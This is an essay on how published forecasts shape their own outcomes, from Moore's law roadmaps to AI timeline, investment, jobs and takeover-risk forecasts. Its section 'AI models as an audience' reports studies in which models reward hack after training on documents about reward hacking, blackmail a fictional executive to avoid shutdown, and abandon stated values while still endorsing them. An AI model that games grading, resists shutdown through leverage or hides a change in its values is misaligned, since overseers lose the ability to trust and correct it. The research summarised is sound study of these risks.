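The best evidence comes from the chip industry's roadmaps, which Spencer and Seidel (2004) describe in *International Technology Roadmaps*. In November 1992 about 200 people from American companies, universities and government met at a workshop that Moore chaired and drew up a 15-year plan. It set out how small the features on a chip should be at each stage, from 0.5 micrometres in 1992 to 0.1 in 2007, and what each part of the manufacturing process would need to get there. Many organisations then used the roadmap to plan their own development and investments.

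When the planners updated the roadmap in 1994, they assumed Moore's law would hold for another 15 years. Many experts doubted this, but nobody could agree on how much progress would slow, so the planners kept the old rate. The law may have been influential partly because there was no agreed alternative.

There is also good evidence against the self-fulfilling account, much of it in Mollick's (2006) history of the law. Moore told Mollick he doubted that his 1975 forecast had much influence when he made it: "I don't think anybody was planning their business around it." If firms were still ignoring his forecasts in 1975, those forecasts probably contributed little to the industry's very fast pace over the previous ten years. Moore also had inside knowledge, since the last point on his 1965 graph was a product that Fairchild had not yet released.

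People also changed Moore's law to fit what happened. Flamm (2004), in *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends*, explains that memory chips quadrupled in capacity every three years, faster than Moore forecast in 1975, and that people informally changed the law to a doubling every 18 months. Mollick found a doubling time of about 26 months for memory chips between the late 1970s and the mid-1990s. Flamm counted components per chip, while Mollick counted transistors per square millimetre, and chips were also getting larger.

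Over ten years, doubling every 12 months multiplies a number by 1,024, while doubling every 26 months multiplies it by about 25. If people call both rates Moore's law, the law's long record of success is weak evidence that the industry was working to meet a fixed target.

Mollick also argues that competition from Japan was crucial in keeping up the pace. Around 1980, American firms ran into problems with a new generation of memory chips that could store 64 kilobits. In earlier years, they would have released the chips late, and the trend would have slowed. But Japanese firms had improved their manufacturing with help from a government research programme, and they reached the market almost two years before most American firms. By 1983, Japanese firms had three-quarters of the world market for memory chips. With this competition, a firm that fell behind would have lost its customers even if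 nobody had known about Moore's law.

The writer Kevin Kelly goes further and argues that the materials determined the pace, so people could do little to speed it up. The roadmaps give some reason to doubt this. In 1991 nearly 100 American specialists considered whether the industry could get about one generation ahead of forecasts by 2000. According to Spencer and Seidel, people in the industry generally thought the technology could advance faster, but questioned whether it would be worth the cost. If they were right, the pace depended partly on how much the industry chose to spend.

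Moore's law was probably not self-fulfilling at first, but it may have become so once firms used it in their planning roadmaps. The size of the effect is unknown, because nobody can say how quickly chips would have improved without the roadmaps. Competition might have produced much the same pace, and the roadmaps might mainly have helped firms avoid being ready too early or too late.

METR's trend is less suited to coordinating an industry than Moore's law was. AI developers have no joint plan to reach a 50-hour time horizon by a certain month, and a company that beats the trend gains customers instead of having to wait for its suppliers. In this respect, AI developers are more like the makers of 64-kilobit memory chips than the planners of 1992. But their suppliers of chips and data centres have to plan years ahead, so a forecast could affect AI more through investment than through developers'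 targets.

### *AI 2027* and its readers

Timeline forecasts predict when AI will reach some milestone, and they rate quite differently from forecasts of next month's scores:

| | A benchmark score next month | AI that can replace the best human researchers by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| **Reaches people with control?** | Yes, developers | Yes, developers, investors and officials |
| **Do they believe it?** | Often, but it tells them little | Opinions differ widely |
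| **Can they change the outcome in time?** | Hardly | Yes, especially by slowing development |
| **Do reactions push the same way?** | Mostly towards higher scores | No |

The best-known example is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed story about how AI could come to exceed human abilities within a few years. It has one ending in which countries and companies race ahead and another in which they slow down. The title refers to the year the forecasters thought such AI was most likely to arrive, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

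JD Vance, the American vice president, seems to have read *AI 2027*. Douthat (2025) interviewed him for a *New York Times* podcast, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, released on 21 May 2025. Vance listed some worries about AI and added, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI #117*). He didn't name the paper or the guest. But six days earlier the same podcast had carried *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, in which Douthat talked to Daniel Kokotajlo about *AI 2027*, so Vance almost certainly meant that paper.

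The remark is good evidence that the forecast reached Vance, who has influence over American AI policy, but much weaker evidence that he believed it. In the same interview, he expected a "relatively slow pace of change" in the economy and didn't think AI would put large numbers of people out of work, which is hard to reconcile with the scenario.

The interview also doesn't show that Vance did anything as a result. Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance replied that he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

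A common objection to scenarios that describe a race to build advanced AI is that they speed up that race. An official who reads that the first to build advanced AI will dominate the world has a reason to try to build it first. Officials in other countries who expect this reaction have a reason to hurry too, much as depositors rush to withdraw their money from a bank because they expect others to do so.

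Kokotajlo and colleagues write on the opening page of AI 2027 that the scenario is "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that they aimed to predict accurately. They also hoped to start a broad conversation about how to reach a good future, offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios, and wrote the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful path.

This answers the charge that *AI 2027* was meant to encourage a race, but a forecast can have effects its authors never wanted. An economist may predict that a bank will fail in the hope that its managers will save it, and set off a run instead. Still, Vance's worry about China doesn't show that the scenario did harm, since he might have given the same answer without reading it. Whether *AI 2027* sped up the race, slowed it or made no difference is conjecture.

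The accuracy of AI 2027 so far doesn't show whether the scenario affected the pace of AI progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Without the scenario, the pace might have been 70% if its publication led companies to work faster, or 80% if it made them more cautious, and the observed 75% is compatible with both.

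### The November 2026 update

Forecasts have clearly influenced other forecasters. On 5 November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI itself was responsible for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%.

Five days later, members of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published new dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). They called METR's report the biggest single influence on their thinking. Even with the fastest assumptions, their earlier model of AI progress had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress that much by November.

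All of these forecasters now think a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. This roughly means AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the best human researchers without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

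*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects several other people's revised forecasts from the two weeks after METR's report, along with objections from sceptics. Many of these forecasts rest on the same report, so anyone studying their effect should treat them as a group, like the two newspapers that predicted the same bank's failure.

METR's report also shows how publishing the *evidence* for a forecast can change the outcome. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Presumably it was concerned that rivals could copy its methods, which they could do whether or not they believed any forecast.

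It is less clear whether the new dates have changed what anyone with control over AI is doing. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay about pacing the development of advanced AI. The timing is consistent with a reaction to the forecasts, but it isn't strong evidence of one, because Amodei could have been responding to his own company's data.

The exchange that followed shows that people who take rapid progress seriously can disagree about whether to pause. Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) replied that AI research should pause as soon as possible, to buy time and to persuade China to negotiate.

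### What the slowdown clause leaves out

Lifland and colleagues made their forecast for 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". In the same post, they said it was incredibly urgent to pause or substantially slow the development of the most advanced AI. If governments or companies did this because of the forecast, the Superhuman AI Researcher might not arrive in 2027, but the forecast would be untested rather than wrong, because its condition would not have been met.

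The clause is reasonable, since forecasters may know far more about technology than about politics, and conditional forecasts are often a good way to handle an audience's reactions. But it excludes one of the most likely ways the forecast could defeat itself. With only about a year to go, people can also slow AI down more quickly than speed it up, because a company can stop training a model in a day but needs much longer to build a data centre.

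Here is an invented example. Suppose a milestone has a 50% chance of arriving by a deadline if nobody publishes a forecast. A forecaster publishes the 50% figure. Investors respond by spending more, which adds 5 percentage points, and governments respond with regulation, which takes away 15. The real chance is now

50% + 5% − 15% = 40%.

The forecast has made the milestone less likely, so it is self-defeating on balance, and the published figure is 10 points too high. Publishing 40% instead might not fix this, because a lower figure would probably cause a smaller reaction. If the combined reaction is proportional to the published figure, it lowers the probability by 2 points for every 10 points published. The fixed point is then about 41.7%, since 50 − 0.2 × 41.7 ≈ 41.7.

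Now suppose the forecaster adds "barring a deliberate slowdown". Suppose also that the regulation's only effect is to create a 27% chance of a slowdown, that a slowdown would certainly delay the milestone past the deadline, and that there would have been no slowdown without the forecast. The extra investment has raised the chance of reaching the milestone in time to 55%, and the risk of a slowdown lowers it by about 15 points, to 40%. But if there is no slowdown, the chance is still 55%.

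| Published forecast | Real chance | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, with no condition | 40% | 10 points too high |
| 50%, barring a slowdown | 55% | 5 points too low |

Over many such cases, the forecaster who used the clause would seem slightly too cautious, even though publishing the forecasts had made the milestones less likely overall. This is because the clause excludes the effect of the slowdown from the test but not the effect of extra investment.

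The forecast could still defeat itself in some ways, such as by scaring investors into cutting their spending. Other cases would be debatable. If companies spent an extra three months on safety tests and the milestone arrived in February 2028, the forecasters could call this a substantial slowdown and critics could disagree. The forecasters could avoid the dispute by stating in advance how long a delay must be to count as substantial.

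### Forecasters who control the outcome

Some of the most prominent AI forecasts come from people who run AI companies. When *AI 2027* appeared, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, within about five years. These executives can help make their predictions true by hiring researchers and buying computers, though money can't guarantee that research will succeed. If one of these predictions comes true, it will be hard to separate the executive's foresight from the company's efforts.

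A company can also commit to acting on its own forecasts. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for how much AI speeds up AI progress, which is met if the company either observes or expects such a speed-up. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

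A forecast can thus have consequences under the policy even if the public never hears it or doesn't believe it. The company only has to accept the forecast and follow the rule, as in the epidemic example, where the government vaccinated people whenever the official forecast reached 50%.

A rule based on expectations gives people time to prepare. If safeguards take six months to put in place, a company that acts on a good forecast can have them ready by the time a speed-up happens, while a company that waits until it has observed the speed-up will spend six months without them.

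The filing shows that Anthropic's forecast met the threshold, but how this will affect the pace of AI is conjecture. The forecast could partly defeat itself if the safeguards take researchers away from other work, or help to fulfil itself if they reassure customers and regulators enough for the company to expand faster. If the safeguards make AI safer without changing its pace, the forecast will be influential without affecting whether it comes true.

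Such a rule also gives the company an incentive to distort the forecast. If meeting the threshold is expensive, the company can put off the cost by predicting slower progress, and it has more of the relevant evidence than anyone else. An outside evaluator can make this harder. METR saw internal data at Anthropic and published its own estimate. Anthropic could remove evidence from the report, but METR could tell readers when its findings depended on the removed evidence.

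## Forecasts of AI investment, adoption and risk

A forecast of next month's benchmark score is mostly about work that developers have already done. Forecasts of companies' data-centre spending, AI adoption and employment are about decisions, often made by people who read the forecasts. People who warn of AI disasters usually hope that somebody will prevent them. All these forecasts rate higher on the grid than forecasts of benchmark scores, although a decision made after a forecast isn't necessarily a result of it.

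### Building for demand that doesn't exist yet

A company has to decide how much computing capacity to build long before customers use it, so it needs a forecast of demand. The new capacity lets developers train better models and serve more people, which creates some of the demand the company expected. In March 2025, Axios' *AI infrastructure's all-out spending spree* described chipmakers, energy producers and AI companies spending to support "an AI-driven world that doesn't yet exist". AI had not yet shown much mass appeal, so existing sales probably can't explain most of that spending.

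Suppose customers will want 20 units of computing, plus another 0.6 units for every unit that companies build, because new capacity makes new services possible. Companies trust a published forecast of sales and build exactly that much:

| Forecast sales | Capacity built | Amount customers want | Actual sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 38 | 30 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 | 100 | 80 | 80 |

The forecasts of 30 and 50 are both accurate, because customers can't buy capacity that nobody built. Every forecast up to 50 is a fixed point, so within that range the industry becomes as big as companies expect. The forecast of 100 raises sales to 80 but is still too high, and a fifth of the capacity stands idle.

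Physical limits can also prevent a forecast from fulfilling itself. If there were only enough electricity for 40 units, a forecast of 50 would fail even though customers wanted 44.

It is uncertain whether real customers will pay enough for AI to support the data-center build-out. According to *Data-Center Buildout Goes Big*, the consultants Bain & Company estimated that the build-out would require about $2 trillion in annual AI revenue by 2030. That is more than the combined 2024 earnings of Amazon, Apple, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. Bain's figure is the revenue companies would need, not a forecast of what they will receive. *Data-Center Buildout Goes Big* also questions whether the American electricity grid can support the build-out.

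The strain already shows in companies' accounts. The Next Web's *Big Tech holds nearly $2.4 trillion in spending commitments for AI* reports that Meta's free cash flow, the cash left after investment, was 91% lower in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, compared the present with the early years of AWS, the company's cloud business, when Amazon invested for years before demand caught up. AWS shows that building early can work, but it is weak evidence of how often it works, because companies that built early and went bankrupt no longer have chief executives to present them as examples.

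### Plans, commitments and forecasts

Many spending forecasts are statements of the forecaster's own plans. Meta, for example, forecasts that it will spend $130 billion to $145 billion in 2026, and it can make that forecast true by choosing to spend the money.

A *commitment* is harder to change than a plan, because the company has signed a contract. In August 2026, Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* reported a Morgan Stanley estimate that seven big technology companies had made about $3 trillion in commitments that did not appear on their balance sheets, on top of $770 billion in debt and leases that did. In late October, Bloomberg counted more than $3 trillion in future commitments for only five companies, but its total included leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. These sums are good evidence that spending will continue, but they don't show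 that customers will want what the money buys.

They also don't show that anyone's published forecast caused the spending. Tom's Hardware's *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (2026) says Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft will spend $745 billion in 2026. An analyst who reaches such a figure by adding up the companies' plans will probably be about right even if nobody at those companies reads the forecast.

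One company's plan is more likely to affect its rivals. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted an analyst who described the spending as "a game of leapfrog". A company that expects its rivals to build more has a reason to build more itself, so one announcement can lead to others. But Fortune also reported that shareholders were getting nervous because the companies were using up their available cash. If investors respond to the announcements by refusing to lend, a forecast of ever-higher spending could be self-defeating.

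### Forecasts of lost jobs

A forecast that AI will replace junior staff can itself affect employment. Employers who believe it may stop hiring trainees before AI can do the work. Firms may buy AI tools because they expect their rivals to. Students may choose different subjects, even if they never read a forecast, because career counsellors may use forecasts to advise them. For example, *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) averages five projections of how exposed each occupation is to AI, to help counsellors advise students.

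Students' reactions can make a forecast more or less accurate, depending on its wording. Suppose 100 computing graduates would compete for 80 jobs, but gloomy forecasts lead 25 of them to study something else. The remaining 75 all find work. A prediction that many computing graduates would be unemployed is then self-defeating, like the forecast of a wheat glut, while a prediction that fewer than 80 would get computing jobs is self-fulfilling, because 80 would have got them otherwise.

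In *Beliefs about Bots*, Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025) tested how employers react to experts' estimates of automation. They asked German tax advisers what share of the main tasks in four tax jobs a computer could do. They then showed randomly chosen advisers how their answers compared with the experts' estimates, which ranged from 57% for auditors to 100% for tax clerks. A control group saw only its own answers.

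The advisers had generally guessed too low, and those who saw the experts' figures raised their estimates, especially for less skilled jobs. Brüll and colleagues found no evidence that seeing the figures changed plans to hire or dismiss staff, or the number of jobs the firms advertised. But it did make the advisers more open to adopting AI and more likely to plan training. The same information could therefore help a forecast of AI adoption come true without affecting whether a forecast of job losses does.

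This is good evidence about one profession over a short period. German tax firms had struggled for years to find junior staff, so they had an unusually strong reason to keep hiring. The experts also described what existing technology could do, rather than forecasting that jobs would disappear. A forecast of mass redundancies might have had a larger effect.

The evidence on students is less direct. Eckhardt and Goldschlag, writing for the Economic Innovation Group, discuss a poll in which 42% of bachelor's degree students had reconsidered their choice of degree because of AI. Another 16% said they had already changed subject. The pollsters didn't ask whether students were moving away from AI or towards it. In 2025, enrolment in the degrees most exposed to AI was 8% higher than in 2017. Enrolment in computer science fell by 8% between 2024 and 2025, but engineering and business, which are also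 highly exposed, gained students.

Even the fall in computer science may not be a reaction to forecasts. Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *AI Pushing Students to Consider Changing Majors* notes that students have heard gloomy predictions along with reports of real job losses. Between 2022 and 2025, employment of early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as software development, fell by 16% relative to other workers. A student who leaves computing because a friend can't find a job is reacting to current conditions rather than to a forecast.

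Studies of AI's effect on employment can't settle this either. In August 2026 Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. A firm may have stopped hiring junior programmers because AI already writes the code, or because managers expect it to next year. Only the second reason involves a forecast, but employment falls by the same amount in either case.

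To separate these explanations, researchers have to vary what people hear. In *Adapting to AI*, Chuan (2026) plans to tell randomly chosen undergraduates how AI has changed various occupations and give other students unrelated information. The study will use university records to track the courses and subjects students choose, and employment data to track the jobs they get. Researchers have also registered *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Career Choice* and *AI Information and High School Students' College Major Choices*, experiments that ask participants about their preferences or intentions. Intentions are weaker evidence than actual choices, since many students who reconsider their degree end up keeping it.

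### Warnings that are meant to fail

In November 2026 the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave three public lectures in Toronto. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he began by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he meant that AI systems would be in charge of what happens on Earth and people could not stop them.

A week later he gave more precise figures in a podcast interview. Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026) reports that he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly higher if developers raced ahead without precautions. He therefore seems to have assumed some precautions when he gave the 10% figure. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports that his three-year estimate was near 50% if AI companies failed to take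 proactive steps. If the companies do take such steps, that forecast will go untested, just as a timeline forecast that assumes no slowdown goes untested if a slowdown happens.

Christiano warned that if AI companies later slowed down for safety, an adversary could steal their training methods and race ahead. He wants the warning to keep this from happening, so he called on the companies to stop improving their training algorithms until their security was good enough to prevent theft, which he thought might take six to twelve months.

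If such a pause halved the one-year risk from 10% to 5%, the chance of a year without a takeover would rise only from 90% to 95%. That would be the most likely outcome with or without the pause, so people could learn little from it about whether the warning was justified or whether anyone had heeded it. As with Y2K, many people would probably conclude that there had never been much danger.

A warning could also make a takeover more likely by speeding up a race, as critics say of scenarios like *AI 2027*. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) summarises Christiano's view that, without a slowdown, there is a one in three chance of AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. A government that believes this might try to build or steal such a system first.

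A warning could also fulfil itself by making people fatalistic. People's reasons to act depend on how much difference they think they can make, as well as on the size of the risk. Suppose a team of engineers thinks its work would reduce a 10% risk of disaster to 5%. After reading a more frightening forecast, they believe that the risk is 90% and that their work would reduce it only to 89%. They now have less reason to continue, although they think disaster is much more likely. Christiano's warning is less likely to have this effect because he recommends a specific action that companies could take. He also thought a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one.

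### Did the warnings change what anyone did?

The interview affected some listeners' beliefs. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, wrote that other recent events had already led him to expect transformative AI sooner, and that the interview added to this shift. But Christiano admitted that few people shared his view about pausing, and two weeks after the interview Anthropic's chief executive called a pause infeasible and undesirable. Christiano has more influence than most forecasters because he sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee, though he stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen. If OpenAI did pause, it would be hard to tell whether his public warning or his work on the board had caused it.

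There is better evidence that warnings affected a lawsuit. On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced AI models. According to Claims Journal, the suit cites company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity, so the warnings affected at least the nonprofits' arguments. The nonprofits might still have sued without them, using other evidence. Christiano's lectures probably did not influence the suit, because they began only three days before it and lawyers usually need longer to prepare a case.

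The suit could help make the leaders' warnings self-defeating if a court stops the development or the companies become more careful. It could also lead executives to keep their worries private, which would reduce the number of warnings without necessarily reducing the danger.

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction, so his case for acting rested partly on a forecast of rapid progress. The timing alone doesn't show that Christiano's warning prompted the speech. Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, but he wants international principles before a dedicated British law, so the announcement doesn't yet restrict what developers can do.

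### AI models as an audience

The text that language models learn from includes predictions that AI will deceive people or resist being shut down. If those predictions make a model more likely to behave that way, they help make themselves true. Researchers call this *self-fulfilling misalignment*, where "misaligned" means acting on aims that the developers didn't intend. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* reports that Alexander Turner, a DeepMind researcher who studies the idea, has called it "pretty hypothetical".

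Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested it by training four versions of a small language model from scratch. One version learned from ordinary web text, and another from the same text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, the researchers added millions of artificial documents, such as news articles, research papers and stories, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well. They then gave each model thousands of scenarios and asked it to choose between an aligned action and a misaligned one. Here is how often the models chose the misaligned action:

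| Training text | Scenarios like those in the added documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI reduced misaligned choices in both kinds of scenario, which suggests that ordinary writing about AI affects models. But the result doesn't show how much forecasts contribute, because the researchers removed news, fiction and research as well. Adding documents about misaligned AI had a much smaller effect, and only in scenarios like those the documents described.

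Before releasing a model, developers give it *post-training*, which teaches it to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. After post-training, the model trained on the extra documents about misaligned AI made fewer misaligned choices than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. But when they added the documents only near the end of the initial training, the increase in misaligned choices persisted after post-training.

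The models were far smaller than leading systems, with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and they only had to pick one of two answers. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a test of the same documents on a larger model, similar to the company's o4-mini. The documents had the expected effect on multiple-choice questions, but a smaller one than in the original study. In more realistic tests, where models chatted with users or carried out tasks, models trained on documents about good AI did not differ consistently from those trained on documents about bad AI. OpenAI's researchers cautioned that they had tried only one set of documents and might have used too few.

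A prediction about a particular model might influence that model more than general discussion of AI does. In an earlier experiment, described in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained Claude models on documents that claimed Claude often *reward hacks*, or gets high scores by exploiting flaws in how it is graded, but didn't demonstrate how to do it. In the largest model, reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% of responses. Documents claiming that Claude never reward hacks lowered the rate to 3.5%. More realistic post-training removed most of the worst effects, such as rewriting the tests that graded the model's code, but some milder effects remained.

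Results from *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) suggest that predictions have most influence where later training does not settle how a model should behave. In the study, models did an invented job, choosing ships for trade routes. Some first read documents describing AI dispatchers that followed a charter of fair rules, even when that cost more. The researchers then trained them on examples in which the fairest ship was also the most profitable. When later tests made them choose between fairness and profit, one such model followed the charter 90% of the time. This fell to 13% if 2% of the training examples favoured profit over the charter. The model still endorsed the charter in conversation, so asking about its values would not have revealed the change.

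In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, the AI Futures Project defends publishing scenarios like *AI 2027*. The group argues that post-training shapes a model's values far more than the text it is first trained on, and that one more scenario is "a drop in the ocean". Tice and colleagues' numbers support the second point, since they added about 5.5 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of documents about misaligned AI, roughly 110,000 times the length of a 50,000-token forecast.

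The first point holds only where post-training covers the situation a model is in. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated why Claude 4 models had blackmailed a fictional executive to avoid shutdown. They concluded that safety training had mostly covered conversations rather than tasks the models perform by themselves, so the models fell back on what they had learned in pretraining about how an AI is expected to behave. Training on documents about Claude's intended values and stories of AI behaving well reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

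That is good evidence that reading can change how a model acts, but weaker evidence that frightening stories caused the blackmail, because good examples might have helped even if the model had never read any bad ones. The stories were also clearly fictional, so a model may respond to what a text describes without treating it as true. If so, adding "this is only a scenario" to a forecast may barely change its effect on models.

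Developers can respond to these findings without asking people to stop publishing warnings. They can remove some documents from the training text, add better examples or extend post-training to more situations. If a warning about misaligned AI leads them to do this, its effect on developers could easily outweigh its direct effect on models.

### Ranking AI forecasts by outcome dependence

The table ranks AI forecasts from the highest outcome dependence to the lowest. The order is a judgement, and neighbouring rows could easily change places. The table separately rates the evidence on whether publishing a forecast changes what its audience does, because a forecast can rank high without such evidence.

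| Forecast | Outcome dependence | Likely direction | Evidence that forecasts have an effect | Best case against this placing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Spending on data centres over several years** | Very high | Self-fulfilling until money, chips or power run short | Weak. Spending came before demand, but nobody has isolated the effect of a forecast | Shortages of power and chips may set the pace whatever companies want |
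| **2. Share of firms using AI** | Very high | Self-fulfilling | Moderate. Information about automation made German tax advisers more open to AI | Firms will abandon tools that don't work |
| **3. AI takeover within a few years** | High | Self-defeating if people take precautions, self-fulfilling if they race or give up | Weak. Warnings have influenced beliefs and a lawsuit | Precautions may fail because nobody knows how to control such systems |
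| **4. A major AI milestone by a given year** | High | Unclear, because some people speed up and others slow down | Weak. Forecasts have mainly influenced other forecasters | Competition may produce the same pace without any forecasts |
| **5. Jobs lost to AI** | Medium to high | Depends on the wording and on who reacts | Moderate evidence of no short-term effect on hiring, from one profession | Employers decide whom to hire, so it could rank as high as adoption |
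| **6. Revenue from AI in 2030** | Medium | Partly self-fulfilling, since new capacity creates some demand | Weak | Companies could create much more demand by cutting prices |
| **7. Misaligned behaviour by AI models** | Medium | Self-fulfilling through training text, self-defeating through developers | Strong in small experiments, weak for leading models | Developers control all of a model's training, so it could rank much higher |
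| **8. A benchmark score in a year or more** | Low to medium | Slightly self-fulfilling | Weak | A famous forecast could make a benchmark into a target |
| **9. A benchmark score next month** | Very low | Almost no effect | Little direct evidence, but developers have almost no time to react | A company could delay a finished model by a month |
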